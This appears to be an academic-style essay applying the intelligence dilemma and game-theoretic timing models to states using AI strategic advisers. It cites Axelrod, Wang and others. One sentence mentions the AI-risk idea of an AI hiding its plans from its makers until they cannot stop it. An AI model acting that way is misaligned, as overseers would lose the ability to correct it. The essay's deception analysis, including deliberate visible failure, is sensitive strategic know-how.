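# Would Acting on Superior AI Advice Reveal It? The Intelligence Dilemma for States with Strategic AI Advisers

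## The intelligence dilemma and how an AI adviser changes it

A state faces the intelligence dilemma when it knows something its enemies do not know it knows. Acting on the knowledge brings a gain but may reveal that the state has it. Gaudion (2021) says the intelligence community has always been troubled by the question of whether to act at the risk of exposing its sources and methods. A newer question is whether a state faces the same dilemma when its leaders take advice from an AI that is better at strategy than their human advisers, while rivals watch what those leaders do.

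The standard historical case is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from decrypted enemy signals in the Second World War, especially German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read orders to submarines in the Atlantic and schedules of supply ships crossing the Mediterranean, often soon enough for commanders to steer a convoy clear or sink a tanker. But each success also gave the Germans a reason to suspect that their messages were being read, because a convoy that always turned away from waiting submarines seemed to know where they were. If the Germans had concluded that the Allies were reading Enigma, they could have changed the system and ended the flow of intelligence, so the Allies went to some trouble to disguise its source.

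The holder is the state with the secret advantage, and the rival is the state that competes with it and watches it. Exposure happens when the rival believes in the advantage firmly enough to act on that belief. If G is what the holder gains by acting now, q is how much acting raises the probability of exposure, and L is what the holder would lose through exposure, then acting is worthwhile when G > qL. For a codebreaker, L is roughly the value of all the intelligence it would have kept getting from the cipher. Winning a major battle may justify a one-in-fifty chance of losing a year of decrypts, but saving one small convoy may not.

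States still face this choice, and non-military uses of intelligence can also endanger a source. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States disclosed intelligence on the movement of an estimated 175,000 Russian personnel. It hoped to deter Moscow, despite a possible risk to sources and methods (NDU Press, 2023). *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes the peacetime form of the problem, in which a state can either signal a secret military capability for political advantage or conceal it so that it still works in a war.

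### What an AI adviser is

Here, an AI adviser is an AI system that recommends strategic decisions to a state's leaders, who then decide and act themselves. Two works with the same title show why it matters that the leaders still decide and act.

Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter listed by the research organisation RAND, imagines nations competing under the guidance of AI models. He distinguishes leaders who take advice from AI but make most choices themselves from leaders who hand over the decisions and then fear taking them back because the contest is moving at machine speed. Mazarr gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had the models react to one another's moves. Based on this, he expects AI agents to trade dozens of moves a day, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. A government that answered every move within minutes, day and night, would look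 automated even if its decisions were mediocre. Leaders who make the decisions themselves are slower, but they give rivals one less clue that they are using AI.

The other work, *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025), is an economist's thought experiment about companies. It builds on Eric van den Steen's formal theory, in which a strategy is the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. Gans gives the strategist two ways to affect a decision. Under control, the strategist's preferred choice takes effect. Under influence, the strategist can only recommend a choice, and the manager who makes the decision follows the recommendation with some probability, which Gans calls agreement. An AI adviser to a state has only influence.

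Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the codebreaker's dilemma to such an adviser. The closest work is *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026), which draws on interviews with senior national security figures, most of them American. They observe that advances made inside a small datacentre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside", and they say it is difficult to decide when a state should release information about clandestine capabilities. They do not ask whether decisions taken on an AI's advice would reveal those advances to the adversary.

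Other writers have addressed related questions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* counts strategic planning among the abilities that could let a small group seize power, and focuses on what the group does with its lead. Writers on AI risk have long discussed an AI that hides its plans from its makers until they can no longer stop it. The intelligence dilemma instead concerns a secret that the AI's owner keeps from a rival. In business research, *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* raises the question of imitation. At one extreme, AI agents explore the market so fast that no valuable positions remain. At the other, they find positions that no imitator reaches.

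### From good advice to a loss

Using good advice harms the holder only if five things all happen:

1. The advice improves the holder's decisions.
2. The rival can see the improvement.
3. The rival attributes it to AI, and not to spies, gifted people or luck.
4. The rival responds.
5. The response costs the holder something.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, every step had a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. A leak, a defector or a boast could also expose the adviser, even if the decisions were poor, but the dilemma concerns only the additional exposure that comes from using the adviser.

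Whether advice improves decisions depends partly on the leaders. In Gans's model, if the strategist is right with probability ν_S, the manager with probability ν_P, and the manager follows the recommendation with probability ρ, then the chance of a correct decision is

ρν_S + (1 − ρ)ν_P.

One of Gans's examples is a firm deciding whether to enter a new market. The AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, and the manager follows the AI 40% of the time. By the formula, the firm's decisions are then right 64% of the time, so a competitor could detect at most four points of the AI's ten-point advantage. The figures are invented, but the same dilution would occur with any adviser whose leaders only partly trust it. Several people whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought AI's military effect would depend more on adoption by institutions than on the technology.

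The AI's advice also may not be better than human advice. Pruet and colleagues list what would enable AI to exceed humans at devising strategy as an open technical question. An article in Military Strategy Magazine notes that predictions that commanders will execute valid but incomprehensible plans from machines assume that large language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning at all. A state could easily wrongly believe that it has a superior adviser, in which case it has no advantage to expose.

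A rival would struggle to see the improvement, because governments make few great strategic decisions and luck heavily affects how each one turns out. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 64% would be undetectable in such a record. Improvement in routine decisions would be easier to see, because there are many of them and their results can be counted. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is most measurable, not where the required reasoning is deepest. The essay is about organisations in general, but if its prediction holds for states, the earliest AI advice may go to the kinds of decision whose results outsiders can also count.

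Pruet and colleagues argue that the improvement might still show up suddenly. Many operations contain what they call traps, moves that look attractive until the planner has looked a certain number of steps ahead. A side that can reliably plan past that depth can set traps that a shallower planner cannot avoid, so the benefit of deeper planning jumps once a side can see past a typical trap. A rival that repeatedly falls into traps has much stronger evidence of the improvement than a slight rise in the other side's success rate would give it. The argument is theoretical, however, and they offer no case of this happening between states.

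Attribution means tracing the good decisions to a particular cause, but the rival sees outcomes that several causes could have produced. If it blames a spy, it will hunt for spies, which leaves the AI adviser untouched but may lead it to some of the holder's real agents. A rival that already knows the holder has leading AI companies needs less evidence to suspect an AI adviser than one that thinks machine strategy is impossible. The rival may also have its own AI to search the record. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, warned Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations", and the same kind of search might detect a change in how a government makes decisions.

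A rival that correctly concludes that a state has a superior AI adviser may still be unable to respond effectively. It may already be spending all it can on AI, or it may try to steal the system and fail. Whether its response harms the state depends on exactly what the rival has learned.

### Three secrets

A state with an AI adviser has three separate things to hide: that it uses AI advice, how good the advice is, and how it built the system. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished openness about capabilities from openness about source code, science and data.

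Good decisions can reveal that a state uses AI and how good the AI's advice is, but they reveal almost nothing about how the state built the system. Someone who loses a hundred games to a chess program learns that the program is strong, and perhaps that it is a program, but not how to write one. Developers do copy AI models by training new ones on their outputs, but this requires a large number of outputs. A rival government sees only a handful of decisions a year, each already altered by the leaders who made it, and none of the adviser's reasoning.

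An AI adviser's construction includes more than the trained model. *Beyond Black Boxes*, which presents a multi-agent system called Aristotle for strategic decisions, argues that purposefully designing and using an AI system can itself give a competitive advantage beyond access to a generic model. A thief who stole only the model might therefore miss part of what made the advice good.

A state can also lose this secret without any theft. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that a clever enough person or machine can find independently. Their example of a technological secret is public-key cryptography, which British government codebreakers discovered and kept to themselves for years before others described it in the open literature. A cabinet's use of an AI adviser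 is a social secret, but much of the knowledge needed to build the AI is technological, so a rival could work it out independently.

The mere fact of using AI may be the least valuable of the three secrets, and a holder would sometimes benefit from revealing it. Gans suggests that a competitor may take an AI-led firm's announcement of new capacity more seriously than a human-led firm's, because it expects the AI to stick to its rules. The firm benefits only if the competitor knows about the AI. The effect would be weaker for a state, because the leaders who take the advice can still change their minds.

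### Losing a source and losing a lead

In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines of its Atlantic submarines, and the British could no longer read that traffic until December. This small technical change shut off the source even though the navy had not established that anyone was reading its signals. *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, from the Saltzman Institute, defines clandestine capabilities as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective, and codebreaking fits that definition.

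An AI adviser fits that definition loosely, if at all. It will still give good advice after a rival learns of it, because the rival has no countermeasure equivalent to adding a rotor to a cipher machine. But the rival can try to reduce the holder's lead by stealing the model or the methods behind it, putting more money and people into building its own, or attempting sabotage, which already figures in proposals for AI deterrence.

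A rival that believes it is facing a deeper planner can also become more guarded and may turn down moves that look attractive, which is the sensible defence against traps. Pruet and colleagues describe a rewarding trap as one that brings a large gain if the other side falls in and only a moderate loss if it declines. Against a guarded rival, the state holding the adviser would take the moderate losses. The rival might also refuse honest offers because it could no longer tell them from traps. And it could plant false information for the adviser to reason from, as the Germans could have done had they known Enigma was broken. The adviser most resembles a broken cipher in this respect, because some of its value depends on the rival not knowing about it.

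The difference changes L, the loss from exposure. Suppose an advantage is worth 10 units a month and would last 24 months if it stayed secret. A codebreaker exposed at the start loses all 240 units. If exposing an AI adviser leads the rival to catch up after 18 months instead of 24, the holder loses only 60 units, and can act on the AI's advice in many cases where the codebreaker should hold back. But a codebreaker loses only the value of its source, while exposure of an AI adviser could frighten the rival into attacking, and the holder could then lose more than the 240 units the adviser was worth.

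How long the lead would have lasted anyway matters just as much, and experts disagree about that. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, reports that open-source models consistently close the gap to the frontier within months. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, likewise finds that AI capabilities spread rapidly through commercial platforms and open-source communities. Both are about AI in general, and a government's private strategy system might spread more slowly. Contributors to the volume that contains Mazarr's chapter also disagree. According to Alnajar's review, the volume's editor, Hal Brands, sees stability as dependent on American advantage, while another contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity and first movers to lose their edge. If Leonard is right, a holder that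 saves its adviser's best ideas for later may find that its rivals have a comparable adviser by the time it uses them.

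## When to risk exposing an advantage: models of timing

A state can usually surprise a rival only by risking whatever makes the surprise possible. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that this is true of broken codes, spies, double agents, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedures, and built one model to cover them all. In the model, a state with such a resource faces a series of occasions to use it. The state knows the current stakes but only how often large and small stakes tend to come up in the future, and its actions don't affect them. If it uses the resource, it collects the current stakes and may lose the resource. If it waits, it collects nothing but has a better chance of still having the resource when the stakes are higher.

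The best policy in this situation is to set a threshold for the stakes in advance and use the resource whenever, and only when, the stakes reach it. Axelrod illustrated this with a dice game in which the player has to pay to stay in while waiting for a good roll. A player who acts on every roll wins $7 on average, and a player who waits for a three or better wins $8.25, the highest average possible. Waiting too long is far worse in this game than acting too early, since a player who holds out for a six loses $3 on average.

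Historians disagree about whether Britain ever followed such a rule even when it meant accepting heavy losses. Anthony Cave Brown claimed that, to protect their source, the British did not act on an Ultra warning of the German air raid on Coventry. Axelrod noted that Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this.

Axelrod also warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large. An opponent that follows the threshold rule does nothing surprising while the stakes are small, so leaders come to trust their predictions as minor crises go as expected, even though the opponent had reason to hold back in those crises. A government watching a state with an AI adviser could make the same mistake after a run of small disputes in which the state had set aside its adviser's best advice.

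Axelrod also concluded that better technology for observing rivals may increase the potential for deception. This could happen if leaders who see more also trust what they see more, because anyone who controls part of what they see could then mislead them further. His suggested remedy for treaties was to carry them out in stages with roughly equal stakes, as some staged withdrawals do, so that no single moment offers an especially large gain from a surprise breach.

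### Stealth and persistence

Thirty-five years later, Axelrod returned to the problem with Rumen Iliev in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They considered a state that knows of a flaw in a rival's computers and must decide when to exploit it. Many such attacks rely on zero-day exploits, which take advantage of flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. The attacker can lose its exploit if the rival notices the attack and fixes the flaw, or if someone finds and fixes the flaw before the attack.

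Axelrod and Iliev gave each resource two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the holder uses it now, and persistence, P, is the same probability if the holder does not use it. Both depend on the target as well as the resource, because a vigilant target notices more attacks and fixes more flaws.

Let f be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, G the average gain when they do, and w the discount factor, which is what one unit of gain in the next period is worth today. The value V of the resource to its holder is then

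V = f(G + wSV) + (1 − f)wPV.

The first term covers the occasions on which the holder acts: it collects G and keeps the resource with probability S. The second covers the occasions on which it waits and keeps the resource with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = fG / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)].

The best threshold follows from comparing the two options on a single day. Using the resource for a stake of s is worth s + wSV, and holding it is worth wPV. So the holder should act when

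s ≥ w(P − S)V.

This is the earlier condition G > qL with its terms filled in. The extra risk from acting, q, is P − S, and the loss, L, is wV, the discounted value of everything the holder could still have done with the resource.

Suppose the stake on each occasion is the roll of a fair die and w is 0.9, the figure that Axelrod and Iliev use. Take a resource with P = 0.9 and S = 0.5. If the holder acts on a roll of 3 or more, it acts two times in three and gains 4.5 on average, so V = 3/(0.19 + 0.24), or about 6.98. The threshold is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5, which confirms that the holder should act on a 3 and pass on a 2. The same calculation for two other resources gives different rules:

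| Persistence P | Stealth S | Act on a roll of | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 or more | 6.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 or more | 4.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | anything | 6.36 |

Stealth and persistence both make a resource more valuable, but stealth lowers the threshold for using it, while persistence raises it. The holder of a stealthy resource can use it on small matters because it will probably be available again, whereas a persistent resource lets its holder wait. In the last row, the resource is nearly as likely to be lost if left unused as if used, so saving it achieves almost nothing, and a lead that is about to expire should be used.

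The best timing also depends on how much the stakes vary. If every occasion is worth the same, as is roughly true for a criminal selling stolen card numbers, the holder gains nothing by waiting. In international affairs, by contrast, the most important events matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.5 again, the holder should now act only on the top two faces, rather than the top four as with the ordinary die. A holder that always acts gives up 26% of the resource's value with the skewed die, compared with 9% with the ordinary one.

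### Four cases and a dispute

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with three cyber operations and one case of economic coercion. Stuxnet was a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It depended on four zero-day exploits, so they judged its persistence to be low. To keep it hidden, its designers made it speed up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, and prevented the control panel from showing the change. The worm escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes are all reasons to strike early, which the attackers apparently did.

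Iran's retaliatory cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little stealth. It affected 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute its timing to high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. They find China's everyday cyber espionage harder to explain, because victims often discovered it and the stakes were not especially high. They suggest that China may have thought its tools would soon stop working, or expected careless targets not to notice.

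Axelrod and Iliev regard the remaining case, China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010, as a mistake. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly stopped exporting them, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so China could not use the same threat again. China's power over supply had high persistence, meaning it would probably have lasted for years if unused, and low stealth, meaning it was almost certain to be lost once used. Axelrod and Iliev therefore argue that China should have saved it for a more important dispute.

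The rare-earth case most resembles that of an AI adviser. Everyone already knew that China dominated the market, and Japan had no hidden flaw to fix. China lost its advantage because other countries spent money to reduce it, and a rival would probably do the same if it learned that a state had a superior adviser.

The four cases offer doubtful support for the model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted in The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, thought the good fit with past examples counted in its favour. But Axelrod and Iliev judged stealth, persistence and stakes after they knew what each state had done, and in the espionage case they inferred what China might have believed from its behaviour. With three adjustable quantities, almost any timing will fit. Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist writing on a University of Kent blog, found the concepts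 very useful but complained that the case studies contain no values for the variables. Hallam-Baker (2014), in *Timing of cyberattacks*, a mailing-list post, quoted Stephan Neuhaus's harsher verdict that the model was useless in practice because nobody could robustly estimate any of its parameters.

Stuxnet shows how uncertain estimates of persistence can be. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on Chrome and Firefox which found that people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the browsers' known flaws over three years. They conclude that an exploit based on one of these flaws would have had persistence close to 1. If Stuxnet's four flaws had been equally obscure, the probability that all four stayed undiscovered for three years would have been about 0.81 (0.95⁴), which is not low persistence. Stuxnet's flaws may have been much easier to find than the ones in the browsers, but Axelrod and Iliev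 offer no measurement of this.

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that the model never properly defines stakes, and that in a polarised government every situation counts as high stakes. They also think that it mixes up stakes with gains, and that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. Their most important objection is that the model leaves out losses. When Germany discovered the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone, the United States lost a source and its relations with Germany suffered. They argue that a model without such losses may encourage states to use cyber weapons early and often.

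Their repair drops the stakes and asks directly when to deploy. If G(t) is the gain at time t and L(t) is the loss, written as a negative number, then a weapon deployed at time τ is worth

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ_{t>τ} w^t { E[G(t)] S^{t−τ} + E[L(t)] (1 − S^{t−τ}) }.

The first term is the gain on the day of deployment, discounted for delay and for the chance that the weapon has expired by then. The sum adds the attacker's expected payoff from each later period, when the attacker receives the gain if the weapon is still undetected and the loss if it is not.

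When gains and losses stay constant or shrink over time, Paulson and Griffin prove that the attacker should either deploy the weapon at once or never deploy it. There is no reason to wait if the gain will never be larger than it is today. The break-even point depends on stealth. With constant gains and losses, w = 0.9 and S = 0.5, their formula gives a break-even loss per period of about 22% of the gain per period. If the lasting loss is larger than that, the attacker should never deploy the weapon.

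They then let the gain rise or fall at random each day. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten steps, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.2, the best moment usually came at the last step if the daily changes were small and around the first step if they were ten times larger. This result has limited practical use because Paulson and Griffin picked the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which no government can do.

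Some of their inputs are also strange. They represent Stuxnet with P = 0.2 and S = 0.8, which would make the worm four times as likely to survive a period of use as a period of storage. For Chinese espionage, the two versions of their model give conflicting results, with immediate use best if gains are constant but almost never best if gains change by small steps. They do agree with Axelrod and Iliev that China used its rare-earth power too soon.

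Their point about losses still holds, and it applies especially to AI advisers, since a frightened rival might attack. The threshold model can easily include such a loss. Suppose that, in the die example with P = 0.9 and S = 0.5, the holder also suffers a loss of 10 in the next period whenever use exposes the resource, which happens with probability 0.4. Each use then carries an expected loss of 3.6 on top of the risk to the resource. The holder should now wait for a 5 instead of a 3, and the resource is worth about 2 instead of 7.

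### What changes with an AI adviser

For an AI adviser, the stake in the threshold rule is how much better the AI's choice is than the one leaders would have made without it. Leaders who ignore the AI will still make a decision, so the importance of the occasion is the wrong measure. Axelrod made a similar point about relevance, noting that a resource that helps with tank operations has little at stake in a battle fought mainly in the air. Even in a grave crisis, if the AI and the human advisers recommend the same thing, the stake is zero and following the advice reveals nothing.

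The models also assume that the holder uses its resource on separate occasions. Leaders would consult an AI adviser continuously, perhaps on dozens of matters a week, and most of its recommendations would look ordinary. The rule still works if the holder applies it to each recommendation separately. Suppose the adviser is worth 7 on the scale of the die and its persistence is 0.9. A proposal that any competent diplomat might have made would add almost nothing to a rival's suspicion, so its stealth might be 0.88. The threshold is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 7, or about 0.13, and the leaders should follow the advice. A manoeuvre so odd that a rival would wonder where it came from might have a stealth of 0.1, which puts the threshold at about 5. So rationing, which means leaving good opportunities unused to avoid suspicion, makes sense mainly for conspicuous advice. Similarly, codebreakers risked less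 by acting on a decrypt when aerial reconnaissance could also explain the action than when nothing else could.

Computer security offers a closer parallel to continuous use. An intruder inside a network has to choose how fast to copy data out. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey, describes work by Durkota and colleagues in which faster copying gives the intruder more timely and so more valuable information for as long as it continues, but is easier to detect. The survey treats speed as the intruder's main choice. A state with an AI adviser faces a similar choice about how often its leaders should depart from what they would have done without the advice.

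Exposure would probably be gradual too, with suspicion of an AI adviser building up over repeated successes. In the threshold model, a resource either survives a use or does not, and the risk is the same every time. But suppose a rival initially puts the odds that a state has a superior adviser at 1 to 20 and will respond once the odds are even. If each success it sees is 1.2 times as probable with such an adviser as without one (a likelihood ratio of 1.2), the odds are still slightly below even after sixteen successes in a row. The rival has not yet responded, but one more success would make it do so. A fixed value of S cannot represent this build-up.

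Axelrod showed that in a broader class of models, where the situation changes by chance, the best rule need not be a threshold. A sensible policy for using an AI adviser would at least have to depend on how suspicious the rival already is. A holder might act freely at first, become more selective as suspicion grows, and relax again after a few visible failures.

The models also treat a lost resource as worth nothing, whereas in the earlier example an exposed AI adviser kept three quarters of its value. In the die game with P = 0.9 and S = 0.1, a codebreaker should wait for a 4, but a state whose AI adviser loses only a quarter of its remaining value when exposed should act on a 2.

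Nobody has the numbers these models require. Cyberattackers have some history to consult. Axelrod and Iliev report that the average zero-day attack lasts 312 days, and that the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without detection. There is no comparable record of states acting on superior AI advice. A state would also find it hard to learn its adviser's stealth from experience, because a rival that has noticed something may keep quiet about it, which makes the rival's silence weak evidence that the secret is safe. Edwards et al. (2017) modelled a similar choice, in which the victim of an attack decides whether to blame the attacker publicly or tolerate the attack, and tolerating it is sometimes more rational.

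### Using a short lead

The holder does not need to know the adviser's stealth when persistence is low. The threshold w(P − S)V can never exceed wPV, because S cannot be less than zero, so low persistence keeps the threshold low however conspicuous the advice. With the ordinary die and w = 0.9, a holder whose resource has persistence below about 0.32 should act on every roll, even if acting is certain to expose it. With the skewed die, the holder should be slightly more patient. If P = 0.3 and exposure is certain, it should pass up stakes of 1 and 2 and act on stakes of 4 or more.

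The case for hiding an adviser is weak if rivals are likely to build an equally good one within a year or so. Experts disagree about how far followers lag, but a shorter lag clearly weakens the case. Axelrod and Iliev applied the same logic to the market for zero-day exploits. The more effort people put into finding flaws, the sooner someone else will find any particular one, so the holder of an exploit should use it sooner and for smaller gains. By analogy, the more laboratories work on machine strategy, the less reason any state has to save its adviser for a later crisis.

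Whether a lead is short depends on how often worthwhile occasions to use it arise. Suppose a lead has an even chance of lasting a year. If a state faces one suitable occasion a year, persistence from one occasion to the next is 0.5. If it faces one a week, persistence is about 0.987, so waiting a week for a better opportunity carries only about a 1.3% chance of losing the lead. Axelrod made this point about peace and war, crediting it to William Harris. Important events are rare in peacetime, so when the danger of losing a resource grows with time, a state that expects a long peace has a reason to use it on lesser aims, such as influencing a rival's defence spending. In a war, with a new battle every few weeks, the same resource is worth saving for the right one. A state with an eighteen-month lead in AI might therefore do best to use its adviser liberally in peacetime diplomacy and more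 selectively once fighting starts.

The argument for using a short-lived advantage immediately is weaker when exposure would frighten the rival, because that loss does not shrink as the lead runs out. A state whose adviser will be ordinary in six months gains little by hiding it, but it also gains little by using it in a way that could start a war. Immediate use makes much more sense if exposure would only speed up the rival's research.

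The threshold models also assume that the rival has a fixed chance of noticing and does not adapt. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledged this and called for a version in which both sides learn and respond. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang 2024) starts from the same Enigma problem but includes an opponent who can detect a player that acts on its information too often. Such an opponent may also reason about why the player is holding back.

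## How a watchful rival changes the calculation

In Wang's model, a rival makes a choice in every round and the holder tries to match it. The holder secretly knows what the rival will choose, so it can succeed or fail at will. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The rival assumes that the holder is guessing, estimates from the record how often the guesses are right, and breaks off all dealings once the estimate passes a limit. Governments rarely break off all dealings, but a government that changes its cipher stops a codebreaker's gains in the same way.

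Wang describes the rival's initial opinion with two numbers, α and β, which work like successes and failures that the rival has already seen. Statisticians call this a Beta(α, β) prior. After s successes and f failures, the rival's estimate is

(α + s) / (α + β + s + f).

With α = 1, β = 3 and a limit of 1/2, the estimate starts at 1/4, rises to 2/5 after one success and reaches the limit after two. A third success in a row would raise it to 4/7, and the rival would break off. So the first two successes are safe, but after that the holder must fail once before each further success to keep the rival from breaking off.

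Failing on purpose is worthwhile only for a patient holder. Once the estimate is at the limit, the holder can either take one last success immediately or fail now, succeed safely in the next round and take its last success in the round after that. The first option is worth 1 and the second is worth w + w², where w is the discount factor, so failing first is better if w is above about 0.618. A holder that gains from doing this once should keep doing it forever, because it faces the same choice after every cycle.

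A more nervous rival makes waiting less attractive. If the limit is 1/5 and the rival starts exactly there (α = 1, β = 4), the holder must fail four times for each safe success. The condition for waiting becomes w⁴ + w⁵ > 1, so w must exceed about 0.857. Less patient holders should succeed at once and accept the consequences.

Wang also found a middle case. With α = 1, β = 3 and a limit of 1/3, the holder must fail once before the first safe success and twice more before each later one. A holder with w between 0.618 and about 0.755 should fail once, then succeed twice, letting the second success end the game.

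A lead that may expire has the same effect as impatience, so the holder of an AI adviser with persistence P should use wP in place of w. With both at 0.9, the product is 0.81, so deliberate failure is worthwhile against the rival with a limit of 1/2 but not against the one with a limit of 1/5. Rivals may also take routine precautions without suspecting anything, which lowers P further. Wang's example is universities that make their members change passwords every year even when there has been no breach.

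### Patterns in the record

Wang admits that the rival would probably notice the pattern of deliberate failures. Someone guessing, with an even chance of success each time, would produce ten rounds of strict alternation beginning with a failure about once in a thousand attempts. A rival that looked at the order of the results as well as the total would soon stop attributing them to luck. Wang suggests that this might not matter, because a holder that fails so often may do so little harm that the rival does not care whether the holder is informed.

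Opponents who only count past moves are easy to exploit, as Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*. They compare the deceiver to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone will bet money. In one of their games, a player chooses between two moves, and the opponent can either try to match the choice to win or sit out for a tiny but certain gain. If the player announces its strategy, it can at best break even. But if the opponent always responds to whichever move the player has made more often so far, the player can alternate between the two moves and win every second round.

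In another of their games, the opponent has one move that is best whatever the player does, so deception doesn't help the player. A rival already spending all it can on AI is in a similar position, so by this reasoning a state gains nothing by hiding an AI adviser from it.

Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, ask what traces a patient deceiver leaves when its opponent does look at patterns. In their model, a predator approaches its prey through a forest that makes noise at random. Each step also makes noise, and the prey cannot tell a step from a natural sound. Each step makes an eventual attack more likely to succeed, provided the prey is not on guard. The predator should always step when the forest is noisy, because the noise covers the step completely, but it has to decide whether to step when the forest is silent.

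Suppose the forest is naturally noisy half the time and the prey relaxes only if it thinks the chance of a predator is 20% or less. If its initial estimate is already that low, the predator can move during natural noise and wait when the forest is quiet, so the prey hears exactly what it would hear in a safe forest.

If the prey's suspicion starts at 50%, the predator cannot do this, because the prey would stay on guard. In the version where the predator calms the prey as fast as possible, it makes so much noise that a single silence is reassuring. By Noor and Payró's formula, a forest with a predator has an 87.5% chance of noise in the first round. A silence cuts the prey's suspicion to 20%, after which the predator steps only under cover. If the noise continues, the predator must become even noisier for a silence to have the same effect, so the chance of more noise rises to 92.9% and then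 96.2%. In a safe forest it would stay at 50%, so a streak that becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts is a sign of a deceiver.

If a rival suspects that a state has a superior AI adviser, the same reasoning suggests that the state could calm the rival by failing visibly at something minor. Suppose the rival expects a state to succeed 95% of the time with such an adviser and 60% of the time without one. Each success then multiplies the rival's odds that the state has an adviser by about 1.6, but each failure divides them by 8, so one visible failure cancels four or five successes. The more capable the rival believes the adviser to be, the more a failure counts against its existence. A rival that understood this would give less weight to failures that did the state little harm.

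Perfect mimicry would be harder for a state than for the predator. The predator can step closer under natural noise without changing what the prey hears, but a state that makes better decisions usually gets better results, and its rivals can see many of them. To leave no trace, the state would have to make its gains where rivals cannot observe them, such as in the terms of private contracts or in crises that never become public.

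A deceiver may also hide one sign of its activity and overlook another. Noor and Payró cite the luxury group LVMH, which tried to take over Hermès by buying 4.9% of its shares at a time, because French law required disclosure of holdings above 5%. The attempt failed because Hermès noticed how little of its stock was being traded. A state that kept its success rate normal could still give itself away by answering complicated proposals too quickly.

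### A rival that can mislead

A rival that suspects a spy can respond crudely by breaking off, or it can keep going and start to mislead. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model this as a game in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, an unfinished draft. In each round, the spy's target learns which of two equally likely conditions holds, such as whether it would do better to fight in the north or the south, and then acts. The spy, which may or may not be able to see those actions, chooses a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means preparing entirely for the south and 1 entirely for the north. Its loss is the square of the distance between that number and the truth.

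A spy who cannot see anything should choose 1/2, and so loses 1/4 in every round. A spy who can see an honest target's actions loses nothing, so seeing them is worth 1/4 per round. But the target can mislead the spy by acting against its own conditions, though it loses c each time it does.

Once the target is certain that the spy is listening, it acts honestly with probability (1 + c)/2 and misleads the rest of the time. The spy's advantage falls to c²/4 per round. If c is 0.2, the target misleads 40% of the time and the spy's advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

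Even after exposure, however, the target does worse than if the spy could not listen. With c at 0.2, it loses 0.11 per round, because misleading the spy lowers its payoff and still gives something away. This is about 15% of the 0.75 per round that it would lose to a listening spy it did not suspect. A holder that benefits from its rival's losses therefore keeps more of its advantage after exposure than the 4% suggests.

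Before exposure, the target has to guess whether anyone is listening. If it puts the probability at c or less, misleading is not worthwhile, so it is completely honest and a listening spy should strike. When suspicion is higher, both sides have to be unpredictable. If the target knew the spy would stay quiet, it would be honest, and the spy would then want to strike. If it knew the spy would strike, it would mislead more, and the spy might do better to wait. Each quiet round makes the target less suspicious and more honest, which makes the next strike more tempting.

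Solving the draft's equations for c = 0.2, a discount factor of 0.9 and an initial suspicion of 50% gives this path for as long as the spy stays quiet:

| Round | Target's belief that the spy is listening | Probability that the target is honest | Probability that a listening spy strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 93% | 46% |
| 2 | 35% | 96% | 62% |
| 3 | 17% | 100% | 100% |

A listening spy rarely waits long, staying quiet through both of the first two rounds only about one time in five. Bils and colleagues assume that an uninformed spy always chooses 1/2, so any other choice immediately proves that the spy is listening. The spy can therefore surprise the target only once, and it has little reason to wait long for a single good round.

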